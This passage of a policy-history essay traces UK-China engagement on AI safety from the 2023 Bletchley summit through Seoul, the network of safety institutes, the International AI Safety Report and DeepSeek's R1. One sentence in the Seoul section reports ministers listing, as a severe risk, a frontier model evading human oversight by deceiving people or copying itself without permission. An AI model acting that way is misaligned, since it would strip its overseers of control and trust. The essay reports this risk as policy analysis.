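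By signing the Declaration, China made a political promise to keep talking, to develop its own risk-based policies, and to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". It did not promise to let anyone else test Chinese models, to publish its own test results, to report accidents, or to limit what its companies trained. The signatories said frontier developers had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans. But the Declaration put no enforceable duty on Alibaba, Tencent or OpenAI, set no deadlines, and assigned nobody to check compliance.

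The signatories also said that their research network would complement "multilateral, plurilateral and bilateral collaboration", where plurilateral means among a limited group of countries. China had thus signed a text that left room for smaller groups to do their own work, and Britain announced one such group the next day.

### The scientists' statement

Some Chinese scientists were willing to go much further than their government. In October, researchers from China, the United States, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe had met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. Bengio convened it with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Yao, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

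The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains a joint statement released on 31 October, the day before the summit. The statement warned that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The signatories wanted governments to make developers register any model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits of frontier developers. They also wanted governments to define red lines that no AI system may cross. Any system that crossed one would have to be shut down at once, along with every copy. They added that leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety.

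The Bletchley Declaration contains none of these requirements. Governments were unlikely to accept them within weeks, while the scientists could propose rules without having to enforce them. The statement's signatories included Zeng and HongJiang Zhang, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, which weakens the idea that catastrophic AI risk was a Western concern that China went along with for diplomatic reasons. Sana Khareghani, a former head of the British government's Office for AI, also signed.

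A separate article that month, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, had four Chinese scholars among its 24 authors. Concordia AI notes that two of the four, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, sat on an expert committee on AI governance at the science ministry, where Wu was a vice minister. Drexel was surprised to see Chinese academics sign such an appeal, because Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions, and he suspected that officials had cleared it in advance. He thought officials might share the worry, or might see talks on safety as a way to buy time for Chinese developers to catch up. Both could be true, and the statement does not show which mattered more. It does suggest that talks between scientists could produce more specific proposals than ministers were ready to sign.

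### Thursday's sessions

Sunak chaired two sessions on 2 November. *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (Ebrahimi, 2023), published that morning, did not list China as a participant in either. The first session, on priorities for the next five years, was for governments and international bodies. The United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN would attend in person, and Japan, South Korea and Singapore would join by video. For the second, on safety testing, Sunak would bring in academics, civil society groups and the heads of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI.

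Other ministers met in parallel on the second day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises three roundtables. Dowden chaired one on five-year priorities, the same subject as Sunak's first session. Donelan chaired one on next steps, where ministers discussed deepfakes in elections and agreed that countries should nominate experts to advise on the new scientific report. Donelan and Cleverly chaired the third, on AI's opportunities and how countries could work together to spread them.

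Reports at the time disagreed about whether Wu attended any of Thursday's meetings. Rappler, a Philippine news site, reported that day that China "was not present on Thursday". At Sunak's closing press conference, a journalist asked why he had excluded China from the final day. Sunak did not answer directly, but said he had achieved the outcome he wanted, with China engaged in the process. On Friday the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had attended. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported that he had been at a "top-level ministerial meeting" but had not appeared in the official handshakes or the group photograph. When Reuters asked why, the ministry referred the question to the British organisers, and a British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries.

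Later accounts also differ. In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray wrote that Wu was at the "closed-door government leaders' meetings" and that nobody had publicly acknowledged this at the time. Hall is a British computer scientist who had just joined the UN's advisory body on AI, and Ray works at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. But *The AI Seoul Summit*, by CSIS, another Washington think tank, says that Britain had invited China only to the ministerial meeting.

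Wu most likely joined the ministers in one of the parallel roundtables while Sunak met his smaller group elsewhere. This fits the programme, Wu's rank and China's description of the meeting as ministerial. It would also explain why reporters watching Sunak's sessions could conclude that China had left. It remains an inference, because Reuters understood that Wu attended the meeting Sunak chaired. If Wu was at a roundtable, he could have heard ministers discuss elections, public services and the plans for the scientific report, all of which were safe to share with China.

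Britain's silence about Wu's presence is easier to understand than Wu's movements. Dowden had told Bloomberg on Wednesday that "like-minded countries" would hold some sessions together and that "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters suggested that Britain wanted to present a united front and that Wu was junior to the others at Sunak's table. After weeks of criticism from his own party, Sunak also had an obvious reason to avoid being photographed with a Chinese vice minister on the day he announced a testing agreement among allies. Beijing revealed Wu's presence within a day, so hiding it achieved little.

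### The agreement on testing

The terms are in *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement the UK government issued as chair. Ten countries and the EU took part: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. So did ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Alibaba and Tencent were on the summit's guest list but were not among these companies.

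The participants agreed that governments had a role in testing frontier models before and after release, especially for abilities that could threaten national security or public safety. Each government would make sure that outside experts evaluated the models developed in its country, working where appropriate with "other governments with aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Governments planned to share the results with countries where a company would release the model, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". They would also work towards common test methods, lend one another staff and collaborate on research. The Chair's Summary records that the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models.

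The statement was no more binding than the Declaration. The governments "plan to" do most of these things, and there is no penalty for a company that withholds a model. But the participants had agreed on much more specific work than in the Declaration, and Britain could already start it through the newly created AISI, whose first task was to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models.

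Such access would give AISI the knowledge Britain had most reason to keep from China. Delegates at Wednesday's roundtable on international cooperation named "a coordinated approach to safety research and model evaluations" as a priority for the coming year, and said countries should work together even where their political systems differ. Britain began that work on Thursday with countries it thought shared its interests.

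Of the 28 countries that agreed the Declaration, 18 did not take part in the testing agreement, including China, India, Brazil, Israel and Switzerland. Singapore did take part, and the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* announced its partnership with AISI to build tools for evaluating models. "Like-minded" countries evidently included more than Britain's military allies. Many of the absent countries had no frontier developer or testing body to contribute, but China had capable developers, so the obstacle was presumably a lack of trust.

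It is unclear whether China rejected the testing proposal or Britain never invited it to join. The Chinese ministry declined to tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the proposal. In its Initiative, China had supported testing in principle. It had also objected to exclusive groups, though the group formed at Bletchley was meant to test models and did not stop China from developing its own.

The arrangement also disadvantaged Britain. Each government would oversee testing of the models developed in its own country, so nobody in the group had undertaken to see that Chinese models were tested. AISI could examine any openly available Chinese model, but only after release and without the developer's help. If a Chinese company came to lead the field, Britain would have no agreed way to test that company's models before release.

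### Was the invitation vindicated?

Sunak defended the decision to invite China in his closing speech. "Some said, we shouldn't even invite China," he said, and others had said that Britain "could never get an agreement with them", but "both were wrong". He told reporters that the decision had not been easy but was "the right long-term decision". In a conversation with Elon Musk that evening, he more modestly called China's signing of the same text as everyone else "a good start". Musk, whose company xAI had joined the testing agreement, had said it would be "pointless" to hold the summit without China.

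China's signature disproved the prediction that no agreement was possible. It also let ministers tell Parliament that the Declaration's signatories represented "a majority of the world's population", which would not have been true without China. But the signature did not resolve Truss's doubt that China would keep its word, because the Declaration contained no specific duties. Duncan Smith had compared the invitation to "letting the cat in with canaries", a worry Sunak had addressed mainly by agreeing the sensitive work without China.

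Critics outside the Conservative Party also doubted that the signature meant much. Drexel told Henshall that anyone who thought the United States and China were "coming together on AI from this summit" was missing the larger picture, in which Washington had declared "something close to economic war" on China. ITPro headlined its article *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. Hall and Ray welcomed China's involvement, but suggested that governments may find it easier to unite around "nebulous long-term risks" than around disputes over disinformation or copyright. If they are right, Sunak's choice of subject helps explain why China could sign, and the signature is weaker evidence that China would cooperate on harder issues.

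Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was more hopeful. He told Henshall that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1968 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though their relations were poor. The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate on a narrow danger, but the 1968 treaty imposed duties and provided for inspections. Drexel replied that American diplomats had tried to keep shared problems such as climate change separate from the wider rivalry, and complained that China kept using those problems as leverage.

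Neither side could prove its case from two days of meetings. But Sunak announced that every country at Bletchley, including China, had committed to nominate experts to work on the scientific report, a promise that would soon be easy to check.

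## Seoul, the network of institutes and the scientific report, from November 2023

Governments left Bletchley with three pieces of work to continue: the summits, the testing of frontier models, and the scientific report. China sent delegates to the next summit, in Seoul, but its government signed nothing there. China was also not a member of the international network that government testing bodies formed later in 2024. It did nominate an adviser for the scientific report, on the same terms as Britain and the United States.

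### The Seoul summit, May 2024

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired a video meeting of leaders on the first day. Donelan and Lee Jong-ho, the South Korean science minister, chaired a meeting of ministers in Seoul on the second.

CSIS reports that the Seoul hosts kept Bletchley's invitation list and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting. This is probably right, because the national leaders South Korea's presidential office listed as invited all came from the G7, Australia and Singapore. However, the office also said that China did not plan to join the leaders, according to Michigan Public (2024), which makes the absence sound like China's choice.

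The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) records what the leaders agreed. The signatories were the EU and the same ten countries that had agreed on testing at Bletchley. They promised to support the growth of AI safety institutes, backed a code of conduct for developers from the G7's Hiroshima talks, and called for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". China would have struggled to accept that last phrase, but no Chinese delegate was present, so the leaders did not need to find other wording.

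The next day 27 countries and the EU signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The signatories included India, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so the hosts clearly did not reserve the statement for like-minded countries. China did not sign. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that China sent people from government, universities and leading companies, and that it took part in that day's discussions on safety. British officials looked forward to "continued engagement with China" but did not explain why it had not signed. Given who else signed, China more likely chose not to sign than was refused.

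The risks described in the statement probably did not keep China from endorsing it. Ministers agreed that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. China had already accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, and its own Global AI Governance Initiative had called for human control.

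The parts about testing would have committed China to more. The signatories recognised their increasing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of risky frontier models developed in their own countries. They planned to share evaluation datasets through their AI safety institutes or similar bodies. They also hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France, on the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. China had promised nothing so specific at Bletchley, and it had no national safety institute through which to share datasets. Either could explain its reluctance, as could the statement's reference to international human rights law.

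The only Chinese signatory at Seoul was a company, Zhipu AI, which develops large language models. It joined 15 others, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company would publish a framework explaining how it measures severe risks, which risks it would consider intolerable, and how it would keep risks below that level. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". No government had accepted anything so strict. Alibaba and Tencent, which had both attended Bletchley, did not sign.

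The commitments gave Britain no view of Zhipu's internal work. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice where appropriate from its home government, which for Zhipu is the Chinese government. The companies had until the French summit in February 2025 to publish their frameworks. Adan, Guest and Araujo knew of only three that had done so when they wrote *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* in autumn 2024: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in October 2025 that Chinese signatories still had not fulfilled their commitments. This supports Truss's prediction that China would not keep its word, but only weakly, because the promise came from a company rather than the Chinese government.

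### The network of institutes

The network began with the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to the leaders' declaration. The leaders acknowledged the Bletchley agreement on testing and announced a shared ambition to develop an international network "among key partners", but did not say what made a country a key partner. Members might share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor incidents, and exchange or jointly write evaluations. The leaders also mentioned research security, meaning measures to stop sensitive research from leaking.

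CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* explains that in September 2024, before the network's first meeting, the US government named Kenya as a member. Germany and Italy, which had signed at Seoul, dropped off the list, and the EU would represent them. On 21 November, in San Francisco, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued a mission statement on behalf of ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce also announced findings from the members' first joint testing exercise, a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content.

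No published rule kept China out. Shortly before the meeting, Adan and colleagues observed that the network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible, and they saw it as more a gathering than an organisation. China had no institute to send, which may have made it easier to leave out, but the members did not require every country to have one. CSIS noted that Kenya and Australia had not yet said clearly whether they would set one up, and both became founding members.

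DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) collected three explanations that observers were discussing in private for why China had no seat in the network. Chinese bureaucracy may have been slow, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. All three could be true. Individual Chinese experts did join some of the San Francisco meetings, so the members were willing to hear from Chinese scientists without giving China a seat.

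The members had good reason to be careful with test methods and results, as Britain had been at Bletchley. Adan and colleagues point out that developers often let institutes test their models voluntarily and might stop if they knew the results would be shared more widely. For the most sensitive methods, the three researchers think sharing might work best among institutes whose countries already exchange intelligence, which would exclude some of the network's members.

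Other information carries very little risk. Their examples include how a government set up its institute, which models to test and for what, and what counts as an incident. They therefore suggested letting particular Chinese researchers, university centres or technical organisations join the network as associates or observers, with access to only some working groups. That way, British and Chinese experts could have agreed on what an AI incident is without AISI sharing any test results.

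Britain was one of the two strongest members. CSIS put AISI's budget at about £50 million a year, while most of the others had around $10 million. Britain also had separate AI safety partnerships with the United States, Canada and France. Adan and colleagues expected Britain and the United States to hold the permanent places in any secretariat. But the United States had launched the network, announced its members and hosted its first meeting, so a British government that wanted to admit China would have had to persuade the Americans first.

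In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. By then Britain and the United States had removed "safety" from the names of their institutes.

### China's missing counterpart

Until 2025, AISI had no single counterpart in China. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the AI policy think tank IAPS, found several government-linked bodies that each did part of AISI's work. CAICT, a think tank inside the industry ministry, tested models for bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". The Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed tests of whether models would help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A national standards committee, TC260, had published a standard for testing what chatbots say, including whether it was politically acceptable.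 Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and the Beijing Academy of AI were better placed for international discussions.

Xue Lan, who runs the Tsinghua institute, told a visiting British Foreign Office delegation on 31 July 2024 that China's size and complexity made it hard to coordinate the many institutions working on AI safety, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Delegation from UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2024). That month Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who had helped convene the Ditchley meeting of scientists, publicly called for China to set up an AI safety institute and take part in the growing network, as ChinaTalk's *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?* reports.

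*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes months of debate over who would lead a Chinese AI safety institute and what form it would take. Rival bodies opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared claiming to represent China's institute. The government avoided choosing between them. In February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris summit, eight existing institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They included CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and Tsinghua.

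CnAISDA describes its role as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar institutions abroad. Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test models itself or take on other work inside China. They thought its leaders' claim of government support was credible, but could not establish its exact relationship with the government. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* was more dismissive, calling the association a loose network without a secretariat or executive body.

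After February 2025, China had an institution to invite, CnAISDA, but still no close equivalent of AISI. A partner in joint testing has to run tests and keep the results secure, and CnAISDA's individual members would have to do that work. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, belongs to the industry ministry and also provides services to the military industry. British security officials would have had an obvious reason to object to sharing test methods with the whole association, but less reason to object to working with one of its university members on definitions or standards.

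### Official talks on AI

British and Chinese officials discussed AI in 2024, usually as one item among many. On 22 April, a month before Seoul, the Foreign Office minister Anne-Marie Trevelyan met Deng Li, a Chinese vice foreign minister. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Deng Li Meets with Minister of State* (2024) lists AI, trade, investment and green development as areas of cooperation they discussed. On 20 September, after the change of government in Britain, the two countries held consultations on arms control in London. The agenda included AI, outer space and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the ministry's *China and the UK Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2024).

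A meeting devoted to AI followed in Beijing on 20 May 2025. Sun Xiaobo, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese side, as he had in London, which suggests that Beijing saw AI partly as a security question. The British technology department sent officials. *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, reports that the two sides supported "practical cooperation", agreed to keep in touch on global AI governance and promised to help developing countries. It does not mention testing, incidents or any joint technical work.

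### The scientific report

The promise that every country at Bletchley would nominate an expert was largely kept. On 1 February 2024 Donelan and Bengio announced a panel of 32 people, from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, to advise on what became the International AI Safety Report. The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* listed China among the countries represented on the panel.

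Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had chaired the Bletchley roundtable on unpredictable advances, holds China's seat. Governments choose their own nominees, so the Chinese government chose Zeng, who had signed a public statement in 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Singer and colleagues note that he also sits on a high-level committee that helps shape Chinese AI policy.

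Panel members can comment on the report but cannot veto it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures for the first report, under which the panel meets at least twice to comment on drafts. Bengio, the chair, seeks agreement among the members and decides if they cannot agree. A member who still objects may have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix. Sunak had modelled the project on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, but no government can block a sentence of this report. The report also makes no policy recommendations, which removes much of what governments would dispute.

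Bengio said at the launch that the Bletchley countries would "all have a hand in its writing", but this overstated their role. Bengio appoints a separate group to write the drafts, as well as senior advisers. Some of the people he chose were also Chinese or worked for Chinese organisations. Singer and colleagues list Ya-Qin Zhang as a senior adviser to the 2025 edition and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI as one of its writers. Neither got their place through a nomination from Beijing, and a writer probably has more influence on the text than a panel member who reads a draft twice a year.

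The arrangement has lasted. An interim version of the report appeared in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025, by which time Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government. The UK government (2025) said then that AISI hosted the secretariat and that Britain would keep providing one until the participating countries agreed on a permanent international home. When the UK government updated its list of the *International AI Safety Report* panel in July 2025, with the second edition in preparation, Zeng was still China's nominee, while Australia and the Philippines had vacant seats.

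The second edition came out in February 2026. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe it as the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date. China Daily, which had mocked the limits on China's role at Bletchley, covered a Washington seminar on the new edition in *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026). The article presented the report as a comprehensive global assessment and emphasised the need for stronger international coordination. One article in a state newspaper is slight evidence, but Britain had reason to hope for this kind of reception when it included China.

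### Why China could join the science but not the testing

AISI was supporting a report that had a Chinese adviser in the same months that it was helping to build a testing network without China. The two projects differ mostly in their material, since Bengio's writers summarise mostly public research while testers produce new information about dangerous abilities. Singer (2024) argued in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* for more cooperation with Beijing, but warned that technical exchanges on safety could improve China's AI capabilities.

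Control also mattered, because Bengio could overrule Zeng's objections to a paragraph and publish, whereas AISI would not be able to take back its methods for testing cyber abilities if it gave them to a Chinese laboratory. AISI also depended on American companies for access to unreleased models. Those companies had no stake in who read the report's drafts, since it was a literature review.

Britain also needed China more for the report than for model testing. Beijing would take the report less seriously without a Chinese adviser, but a test of an American model gives the same result whether or not China takes part.

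These reasons justify keeping test results and sensitive methods from China, but they do not explain why China had no place in the network's easier work, such as defining incidents. A panel seat like Zeng's could have been a workable model for that. The more likely causes are American reluctance, general distrust and, until February 2025, the lack of an obvious Chinese body to invite. Singer thought Britain already had the expertise to judge which technical exchanges were too risky. He wanted both governments to set up ways for their AI safety authorities to meet in an emergency, and to fund independent research into checking developers' own safety tests.

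## Labour's first months, July 2024 to January 2025

Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024 and Keir Starmer became prime minister. The new government inherited Sunak's policy of protecting Britain, aligning with allies and engaging with China. It also inherited AISI, the scientific report and a place in the network of institutes then forming without China. Labour had promised to audit relations with China, take a new approach to Beijing, and introduce binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models.

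### Cooperate, compete, challenge

In October 2024, as David Lammy, the new foreign secretary, arrived in Beijing, the UK government said in *Foreign Secretary visits China* that Britain would cooperate with China where possible, compete with it where necessary and challenge it "where we must". Britain would cooperate on shared interests, such as the move to green energy, and challenge it over serious differences, such as Hong Kong and China's support for Russia's war in Ukraine. The government gave no example of competing, but this presumably covered industries in which Britain wanted to lead, or at least not to depend on China.

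AI falls under all three parts of Labour's China policy, which was to cooperate, compete and challenge. A terrorist who used a model to plan a biological attack would endanger both countries, which is a reason to cooperate. AI is also an industry that Labour was counting on for growth, and a tool that the Chinese state could use for hacking or spying. The policy doesn't specify what to do when one project falls under two headings. If AISI showed a Chinese laboratory how to test a model for dangerous abilities, it would be cooperating on a shared risk and perhaps also helping a competitor.

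Singer wanted Lammy to treat AI safety as an area for cooperation. He expected the audit to change little on human rights, Chinese investment in critical infrastructure or Chinese influence operations, and thought AI safety was one of the few subjects on which the two governments' security interests had converged. Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had both called for measures to prevent people from losing control of AI. In July the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that set its long-term economic and social plans, had linked AI safety to national security. These statements are good evidence that Chinese leaders were worried, but they don't show how much Beijing would let foreigners see.

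Lammy, Starmer and Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, all met Chinese leaders before the audit was completed in June 2025. In *As the UK government seeks greater engagement with China, a clearer strategy*, a comment for Chatham House, Matthews (2025) accepted that such talks could be useful, but thought ministers should have had a clear strategy first for countering covert influence and managing economic and technological dependence.

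### Kyle's planned law and his view of China

In July, the AI minister Feryal Clark confirmed in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence: Regulation* (2024), that the government would legislate to "place requirements" on developers of the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, explained the plan to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 5 November (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). The law would make an existing voluntary code binding, so developers would have to submit models for testing before release. It would also make AISI an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers.

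Kyle described the code's signatories as the American frontier labs and Google DeepMind, and did not mention Chinese developers. The law could have removed one difficulty with wider sharing, because the American companies would no longer have been free to withdraw from testing if they disliked how AISI handled the results. But ministers had not introduced a bill by the end of January 2025.

In the same session Kyle told the peers that Britain had to work with "like-minded countries and try as much as possible to engage with China". This was Sunak's policy in almost the same words. In October 2023 Sunak had spoken of "at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers, and at Bletchley he had made an agreement on testing with like-minded countries only. Kyle thanked Sunak by name for creating AISI, calling it "a wise thing to do". Labour had also chosen Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two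 representatives preparing the Bletchley summit, to write its plan for AI and the economy.

In a written answer of March 2025, *China: Foreign Relations*, Foreign Office minister Catherine West said that her department had maintained regular contact with Chinese counterparts on AI safety since Bletchley. As far as the public record shows, Labour did not try to change who took part in testing. On 20 November, Kyle told MPs that the network of institutes was meeting for the first time that day, and he presented Britain's founding membership as an achievement (*Oral Answers to Questions*, Parallel Parliament, 2024).

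Labour increased contact with China. Sunak had sent his foreign secretary to Beijing and had spoken to Li at a summit, but Starmer wanted regular meetings between senior ministers, largely to support economic growth. AI was one of many subjects discussed at these meetings.

### What each government reported

Starmer first spoke to Xi by telephone on 23 August 2024. Xi proposed more cooperation in "financial services, green economy and artificial intelligence", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's summary, *Xi Jinping Speaks with U.K. Prime Minister Keir Starmer on the Phone* (2024). Downing Street's summary, *PM call with President Xi Jinping of China* (2024), covers trade, education, climate and global security but not AI.

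Lammy met Wang in Beijing on 18 October, and the UK government's *Readout* lists "the safe use of AI" among the areas for cooperation, along with the green transition, development and global health. Xinhua's *Chinese FM holds talks with British foreign secretary* (2024) reports that Wang offered cooperation in science and technology and Lammy in technology, but it does not mention AI. Lammy also met a vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, that day, and Xinhua's report of their conversation, *China expects stable, mutually beneficial ties with UK* (2024), does not mention AI either.

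Starmer and Xi met at the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro on 18 November, the first meeting between leaders of the two countries in six years. Xi said that they should "strengthen global governance on artificial intelligence", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's summary, *Xi Jinping Meets with UK Prime Minister Keir Starmer* (2024). British officials again left AI out of their own summary, *PM meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2024), which covered trade, health, education and climate.

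Governments choose what to put in these summaries, so an omission does not prove that nobody raised the subject. The wording is more informative. In August Xi had presented AI, along with finance and green industry, as a business opportunity, and in Rio he used the language of his Global AI Governance Initiative. The one British reference to AI was about safety. The two governments agreed that AI was a subject for cooperation, but they still had different ideas of what that cooperation meant.

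### The channel agreed in Beijing

Britain and China agreed joint wording on AI in January 2025, when Reeves went to Beijing to revive economic talks last held in 2019. On 11 January she and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, agreed 69 points. In the 51st, the two sides "commit to holding a channel of communication on AI", according to the UK government's *2025 UK-China Economic and Financial Dialogue Outcomes Document* (2025). They also welcomed the contribution of the AI Safety Summits, which Britain had started, and the World AI Conference, which China holds in Shanghai. China thus mildly endorsed the summits, although it had not signed their last ministerial statement, and Britain mildly endorsed a conference at which Beijing promotes its own approach.

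Reeves and He did not specify who would use the channel, how often, or for what. It was not yet a channel for reporting incidents. The AI commitment appeared among points on development banks and the world economy. Elsewhere in the document, which was not legally binding, the two governments promised regular talks on science and technology, giving climate, health, energy and food security as the examples. They also promised to make better use of existing channels to discuss the security implications of their economic links.

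Neither government publicised the channel. The Treasury announced the visit in two UK government publications, *Chancellor marks £600m of secure growth for UK economy in Beijing* (2025) and the fact sheet *2025 UK-China Economic and Financial Dialogue* (2025). Neither mentions AI, though both mention pork and pet food. The most likely reason is that the Treasury was presenting the trip as worth £600 million to the economy over five years, and nobody could estimate the monetary value of talks about AI. Xinhua's *China, UK vow to strengthen economic, financial cooperation* (2025) does not mention AI either. Yet Wong's *China calls for closer financial ties with Britain*, in the South China Morning Post, reported that He Lifeng had called for closer cooperation in AI, financial services and biomedicine.

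### The objections in Parliament

Critics of these meetings focused on human rights and security. Priti Patel, the Conservative shadow foreign secretary, objected to the meeting in Rio, according to the BBC's *We want 'strong' UK-China relationship, says Starmer*. The day after the meeting, a Hong Kong court jailed 45 pro-democracy activists. MPs also pressed Starmer to secure the release of Jimmy Lai, a British newspaper publisher imprisoned in Hong Kong. Starmer told them that "the world is safer when leaders talk", as quoted in Alliance News' *UK PM insists "world safer when leaders talk" after China discussions* (2024). This is a good argument for talking about dangers either side might misread, which would include an AI accident, but a weaker one for seeking Chinese trade and investment, which was a large part of what Labour wanted.

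Some of the sceptics had a personal grievance, because Beijing had sanctioned several British parliamentarians in 2021, including Duncan Smith, who later opposed the Bletchley invitation. The Treasury said Reeves had told her hosts the sanctions were "completely unwarranted and unacceptable", and had also raised Chinese interference in British democracy and malicious cyber activity.

Reeves (2025) told Parliament on 13 January that security and growth were "not opposed" but "mutually reinforcing", in reply to those who thought Labour was trading one for the other. This is plausible for the economy as a whole, since a richer country can afford better defences, but the two may still conflict in individual cases. For example, a cheap Chinese AI model might make British companies more productive while exposing their data. Ministers had to give their view of one such model before the end of January.

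### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company thought to have only a few hundred employees, released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. Commentators judged it as good as o1, one of OpenAI's best models, and DeepSeek said it had spent a fraction of what its American rivals had. DeepSeek's app went to the top of Apple's download chart, and the chip company Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in a day. R1 made Cleverly's description of China as "one of the leading nations in AI tech" much harder to dispute than it had been in 2023.

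People could use R1 through DeepSeek's app or, because it was an open-weight model, run it on their own computers. The app sent their messages to DeepSeek's servers, so the Chinese state might be able to obtain them. A company that ran R1 itself could avoid sending its data to DeepSeek, but it would still be using a model that DeepSeek had trained under Chinese censorship rules. The app declined to answer when users asked what had happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989.

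Ministers' advice was mostly about the DeepSeek app. On 28 January Kyle said people should "make their own choices", because the government had not had time to understand it fully, which he called "a good reason to warn against it". He did not plan to download it himself, according to *DeepSeek*, an article by Walters, Maitlis and Goodall for the News Agents podcast. Kyle would not tell them whether the government was investigating DeepSeek in particular, only that it looked into such advances as a matter of "routine". Ministers did not describe any security review.

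Three days later Clark also called the app "a personal choice" and advised users to be alert to the risks and to know how DeepSeek would use their data. The government was more worried in private, and officials were asking businesses to be careful about what they shared with DeepSeek and other Chinese apps, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2025).

Other governments went further. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the DeepSeek app, and the Pentagon restricted access to it. Britain had already banned TikTok, another Chinese-owned app, from government phones. When an MP asked whether the Home Office had considered banning its officials from using DeepSeek, the minister Diana Johnson cited the government's "robust set of security policies" on handling information (UK Parliament, 2025). Labour's caution about a ban fitted its hopes for better relations with Beijing, but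 there was also a practical case for caution, since banning the app would not have removed the copies of R1 that people had already downloaded.

Walters and colleagues noted that some senior Conservatives had expressed fears about DeepSeek. Ross Burley, a co-founder of the Centre for Information Resilience, which is partly funded by the British and American governments, told The Guardian that Beijing "weaponises its tech dominance for surveillance, control and coercion". He warned that Chinese AI could feed disinformation campaigns if left unchecked. The danger would be greatest if millions of people relied on one Chinese app for information. Businesses running their own copies of R1 would be less exposed because DeepSeek could not read their data or switch the model off, but they would depend on Chinese developers for the next version.

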